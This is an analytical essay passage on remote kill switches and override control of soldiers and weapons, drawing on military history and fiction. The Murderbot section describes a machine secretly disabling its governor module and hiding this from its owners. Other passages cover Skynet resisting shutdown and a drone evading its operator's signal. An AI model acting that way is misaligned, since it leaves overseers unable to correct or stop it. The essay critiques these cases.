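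Prison is a weak threat to someone who expects to die in the next attack. Armies sometimes need a rearguard to hold a hopeless position so that others can escape, but loyalty to comrades can persuade soldiers to do this. Commanders who can force soldiers into any attack have less reason to check whether it makes sense. Examples include the 168th Division's assaults without artillery and the repeated Russian infantry attacks that soldiers call "meat storms". Dima, by then an officer, refused to order his men into one. He told the BBC that military police arrested him and that his captors tortured him for 72 days.

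### When the soldier is right to refuse

The strongest objection to a kill switch for soldiers is that departing from orders is sometimes the correct act. On 16 March 1968, American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. During the killing, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of civilians and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. He then arranged for the civilians to be flown out, and thirty years later the Army gave him a medal for his actions.

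Supporters of coercion can reply that cases like Thompson's are rare and that most soldiers who leave their posts are frightened or exhausted. Whether the device would save lives overall also depends on how many deaths each departure causes or prevents. Suppose that out of 1,000 departures, 980 are desertions that each cause an average of 0.02 deaths among comrades, and 20 are refusals to kill prisoners or civilians that each save two lives. A device that prevented all 1,000 would save about 20 lives but lead to 40 deaths. If each desertion caused 0.05 deaths instead, the device would save 49 lives and still lead to 40 deaths. The little evidence available doesn't favour the device, since Soviet divisions with more secret police had fewer desertions but apparently more deaths.

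The device would also let the wrong person decide whether a disobedient soldier dies. An army might promise to spare soldiers who refuse unlawful orders, but the commander who gave the order, or someone who answers to that commander, would probably control the switch. The UN Human Rights Council (2025) reports that Russian deserters described multiple situations in which commanders ordered them to kill prisoners. Those commanders would have been very unlikely to accept a refusal as legitimate.

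Soldiers who obey such orders aren't safe either. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, three Russian soldiers have received life sentences over the killing of surrendered Ukrainians, supposedly on their commanders' orders. A soldier in that position risks execution for refusing and life in prison for obeying. At present, he has some chance of getting away, or of convincing a comrade not to shoot.

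A comrade's refusal to kill is also a safeguard, and an implant would bypass it because commanders wouldn't need to ask anyone. One soldier from the 139th Assault Battalion said that when commanders first told ordinary soldiers to finish off the wounded, the soldiers refused, and the commanders had to do it themselves.

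## What fictional cases show

No country has had to recall nuclear bombers from a mistaken attack, and as far as outsiders know, no army has put chips in its soldiers' heads to control them. Writers and film-makers have imagined both in detail. A careful plot sets out the conditions for a failure, and readers can check whether real weapons and armies meet them. The stories can't show how often a remote-kill mechanism would fail, because the writer decides the outcome.

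### The recall in *Fail Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*

In the film *Fail Safe* (1964), a computer fault sends six American bombers towards Moscow with what looks like a valid attack order. Soviet jamming at first blocks the recall. When the jamming stops, the bombers' commander, Colonel Grady, hears his wife beg him over the radio to turn back, but he fears a Soviet trick and flies on. His bomber destroys Moscow, and the American president has New York destroyed in return, to prevent a wider war.

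The recall reaches Grady but fails authentication, because he can't tell a real recall from a fake one. His distrust is reasonable. Suppose one attack order in 1,000 is a mistake, that headquarters always sends a recall after a mistake, and that in a real war the Soviets would fake a recall half the time. The chance that a recall is genuine is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5) ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. If a recall had to include a code that the Soviets could forge in only 1 war in 100,000, the same sum would give about 99%. (The inputs are illustrative.)

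The bombers in *Dr. Strangelove* (also 1964) do have such a code. A deranged general, Jack Ripper, orders them to attack the Soviet Union, and their radios then accept only messages that begin with three letters that only he knows. The bombers are two hours from their targets. If each of the 26³ = 17,576 possible codes took 12 seconds to send, there would be time to try about 600 of them, which gives a 3% chance of success. The code therefore blocks messages from the Pentagon as effectively as it would block messages from the Soviets. Keeping a second copy of the code at headquarters would have solved this problem, but it would also have given spies another place to look for it.

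Ripper's deputy eventually works out the recall code, and the surviving bombers turn back, except for one that can't receive the order because a Soviet missile has wrecked its radio. That bomber sets off a Soviet doomsday machine, which nobody can switch off because it explodes if anyone tries.

### What the real bombers could do

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans in the early 1960s, told The Real News Network that the real system had no authenticated stop order, so nobody could call crews back once they had received a valid order to attack. The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018) reports that some bombers would have needed up to 12 hours to reach their targets, and that their crews had instructions to disregard unauthenticated orders to stand down.

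The official reason for leaving out a stop code was that the Soviets might learn it. The same fear of stolen codes kept destruct mechanisms off American missiles. Air Force officers told Ellsberg they also worried that the president might lose his nerve, or accept a Soviet surrender, while the bombers were still on their way. If Ellsberg's account is right, the officers left out the code partly to keep it from the president, who had the lawful authority to use it.

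The main safeguard, called "positive control", came earlier in the flight. Bombers sent up during an alert turned for home unless they received an order to attack, so a lost radio link would have prevented an attack. In *Fail Safe* a false attack order defeats this safeguard, and in *Dr. Strangelove* an officer abuses it.

Positive control also relied on the pilots. Ellsberg asked a major who commanded ten nuclear-armed aircraft in South Korea what would happen if he launched them on a false alarm and no further order came. The major thought they would come back, then added, "Most of them." If each pilot had a 95% chance of returning, there was only about a 60% chance that all ten would return.

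The Air Force disliked how Hollywood portrayed it and refused to help make *Fail Safe*, which ends with a notice that, according to the military, its safeguards ensure that such events can't happen. The Air Force also made its own documentary, *SAC Command Post*, to show that nobody could launch an unauthorised attack. Burr (2010), in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*, found no evidence that anyone ever screened it. The documentary was less accurate than the satire *Dr. Strangelove* on two points. It omits how far bomber crews could have used their weapons on their own initiative, and it omits President Eisenhower's secret arrangement for commanders to order nuclear strikes in an emergency, which resembles the "Plan R" that General Ripper exploits in the satire.

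*Fail Safe* also shows the last resort, shooting down one's own weapon. The president sends fighters after the bombers, but the fighters can't catch aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound and run out of fuel over the Arctic. An American fighter caught the errant Reaper in 2009 because the drone was much slower. In *Fail Safe*, the president then helps the Soviets shoot the bombers down, which is sensible because the Soviet defenders are in front of the bombers and his own fighters are behind them. But the Soviet commanders ignore American advice about which aircraft matters most, and Grady's bomber gets through.

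### The droid army in *The Phantom Menace*

In the 1999 *Star Wars* film *The Phantom Menace*, an army of robots controlled by a ship in orbit is winning a battle on the planet Naboo. A boy in a starfighter blows up the ship, more or less by accident, and every robot on the battlefield stops at once.

Like a ground robot with a wireless emergency stop, the droids move only while they receive a signal. This rule is good for the people of Naboo and anyone worried about droids running amok, but bad for the army's owners, because their enemy can stop every droid by destroying one ship. If that ship has a 5% chance of being lost in a battle, so does the whole army. With three ships, any one of which could keep the droids going, the chance would fall to about 1 in 8,000, provided the losses were independent. But anyone who wanted to halt the army by cutting its signal would then have to silence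 all three.

Real military forces also share communication links. On 24 July 2025 the Starlink satellite network failed for about two and a half hours, and the head of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it was down along the entire front. Ukraine's drones didn't all drop to the ground, partly because many small ones take commands directly from an operator's radio. Weapons also differ in what they do when they lose their link, so a modern droid army would be more likely to scatter than to stop.

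### Order 66

The override in *Revenge of the Sith* (2005) works almost perfectly. Chancellor Palpatine, the head of the Republic, is secretly its enemy. He sends the Republic's cloned soldiers a short command, Order 66, and they kill the Jedi generals they have served under for years.

The film doesn't mention implants, and the clones appear to choose to obey. The animated series *The Clone Wars* later explained that each clone has a chip in his brain that makes him carry out the order. The difference matters morally because a soldier who chooses to obey has ignored his duty to refuse unlawful orders, while one compelled by a chip is another victim.

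Authentication doesn't help here, because Palpatine has the authority to command the army. A code can confirm who sent an order, but not whether the sender should be obeyed. Requiring a second person's approval might have helped, as long as Palpatine didn't choose that person. The generals also can't inspect the chips, because they didn't build the army, and its makers tell them that the chips keep the clones from becoming too aggressive.

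The least realistic part is how reliable and secret the chips are. The clone army has about 1.2 million soldiers and the war lasts about three years, so even if each chip had a one-in-a-billion chance of misfiring each day, about one would go off early.

In *The Clone Wars*, a clone called Tup shoots a Jedi during a battle because his implant misfires. A friend works out the cause, but nobody believes him in time. Real implants would probably misfire far more often, and somebody would investigate.

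A later series, *The Bad Batch*, follows a squad whose genetic mutations help most of its members resist the order. Variety among soldiers limits what one person can do with a single command, much as giving each unit its own code would.

### Murderbot and its governor module

The narrator of Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017), the first of the Murderbot stories, is a security unit, part machine and part cloned human tissue, that a company rents out to guard people. Its "governor module" can punish it with pain for disobeying, or kill it. The unit, which calls itself Murderbot, has secretly disabled the module but doesn't go on a killing spree. It watches thousands of hours of television, does its job with some reluctance, and risks its life for its clients.

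Murderbot once killed 57 people. It blames a cheap governor module that malfunctioned, and says it disabled the replacement so that this couldn't happen again. (In the second book it learns that malware was responsible.) In the first book, a rival group plugs override modules into another team's security units, which then kill the people they were guarding. When the attackers plug one into Murderbot, it shoots itself before the module can take over.

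The stories distinguish obedience from good conduct, which the use of a kill switch tends to conflate. The units under outside control commit the massacre, and Murderbot, which has escaped control, prevents another. Murderbot fails badly by the standard of corrigibility because it has disabled a safety device and hidden this from its owners.

Murderbot's clients can't follow its thoughts as the reader can, so they have more trouble judging whether it is safe. If 1 freed unit in 100 would eventually turn on its clients, it could look just like the other 99 for months. Murderbot shows that disobedience needn't lead to violence, but one decent unit is too little evidence that removing the governor modules from all of them would be safe. The example also doesn't apply to today's loitering munitions, which have no affection for anyone, so removing their stop command only makes them harder to stop.

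### The implant in "Men Against Fire"

"Men Against Fire", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, is about a soldier called Stripe who hunts "roaches", which look to him like monsters. When his brain implant malfunctions, he sees that they are frightened people. The implant has been altering what he and his comrades see and hear so that they will kill without hesitation.

The army doesn't need to punish Stripe for refusing an unlawful order, because his implant keeps him from recognising one. The implant removes the safeguard of a soldier's own eyes, which worked at My Lai when Hugh Thompson saw the killing and intervened. Stripe is like a munition whose software has labelled a bus as a troop carrier, except that in his case the mislabelling is deliberate.

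An army psychologist then shows Stripe a recording in which he agrees to the implant and to forgetting that he agreed. This is poor consent even if nobody pressured him at the time. He can't reconsider a decision he doesn't remember, and the implant hides the facts that might change his mind. When the psychologist offers him a choice between having his memory wiped again and sitting in a cell while the implant replays his killings, he chooses the wipe.

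The episode takes its title from a 1947 book by S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian, who claimed that no more than about a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in battle. The psychologist uses similar figures to justify the implant. Later historians found little sign that Marshall had collected data to support his claim, so failure to fire may be much less common than the episode suggests.

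No known device can rewrite a soldier's vision like this. The US Army has developed goggles that overlay maps and other information on the wearer's view, but a soldier can take them off. A milder version of Stripe's problem would arise if goggles marked a person as hostile and the soldier trusted the label.

### Rebellion, malfunction and instant switches

These plots are unusual because none depends on machines deciding to overthrow people. The best-known story about military AI is probably the *Terminator* series, in which a defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war after its operators try to switch it off. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) draws on a catalogue of 300 mostly Western works about AI. Its eight common storylines include an "uprising", but none is about malfunction. When asked what such stories overlook,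 some members of the public raised malfunctions themselves, particularly in the United States.

Fiction's emphasis on rebellion points to the wrong remedy. Skynet has a reason to resist being switched off, so its makers needed a switch it couldn't reach. The Patriot batteries of 2003 had no reason to resist, but their crews lacked good information.

In *Terminator 2* (1991), by contrast, a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy and follows his orders. At the end it asks to be destroyed because its parts could be used to build Skynet. It can't destroy itself, so the boy's mother lowers it into molten steel.

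Switches in fiction also tend to work at once. The droids freeze, and the clones turn on their generals within seconds. A real munition in a dive needs time and height to pull out. Films also shorten the time it takes to recognize a mistake. In *Fail Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, the president learns early on that the attack is a mistake, and the suspense comes from trying to stop it. Aboard the *Gettysburg* in 2024, the people giving the orders didn't know they were making a mistake.

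### Do the stories change people's minds?

Critics of the campaign against autonomous weapons have weak evidence for their claim that its talk of "killer robots" exploits a fear people have learned from films. In an early survey, Carpenter, an American political scientist, found that support for a ban campaign didn't change when the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of a neutral description.

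She and Kevin Young later ran an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they describe in Good Authority. They asked half the sample about autonomous weapons after asking which science-fiction films and series they had seen, and asked the other half in the reverse order. Neither this reminder of science fiction nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. However, the researchers couldn't randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched, so those who already distrusted such machines may have watched more films about them.

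People's own accounts suggest a larger influence. Bode's team surveyed about 500 people in each of four countries in 2022–23. In India, 57% said fiction had influenced their views on whether to regulate military AI, as did 51% in the United States, while 51% in Japan were unsure. These figures may not contradict the experiment, because people are often poor judges of what has shaped their opinions, and Bode and colleagues acknowledge that their questions required a lot of introspection. Respondents most often named the hopeful storyline as an influence, in which AI produces smarter weapons that can protect people, rather than the uprising.

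Public support for autonomous weapons seems to depend more on how a survey question describes their purpose than on whether it reminds people of a film. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a 2015 American experiment in which 41% supported the weapons when they were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61% when they were described as more effective and as protecting American soldiers. *Adopting AI* (2023) suggests *The Terminator* as one possible reason for low public support, but does not test the idea.

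Stories may affect what people can picture more than what they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 Hungarian students about AI and robots in general, and 50 of them brought up science fiction without prompting. Most thought the films exaggerated. One said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. An engineer who reports that a drone has learned to avoid its operator's signal could easily be dismissed for this reason.

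Officials use the same films to argue for different policies. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and asked how anyone would know what was in such a machine's mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make faster decisions, even if those decisions are bad. Reynolds (2023), who collected these remarks, argues that they draw attention away from the more mundane software that already processes data for targeting decisions. When that software makes a mistake, there is no robot to shoot down, and by the time a weapon is in the air, the mistake may look like an ordinary order.
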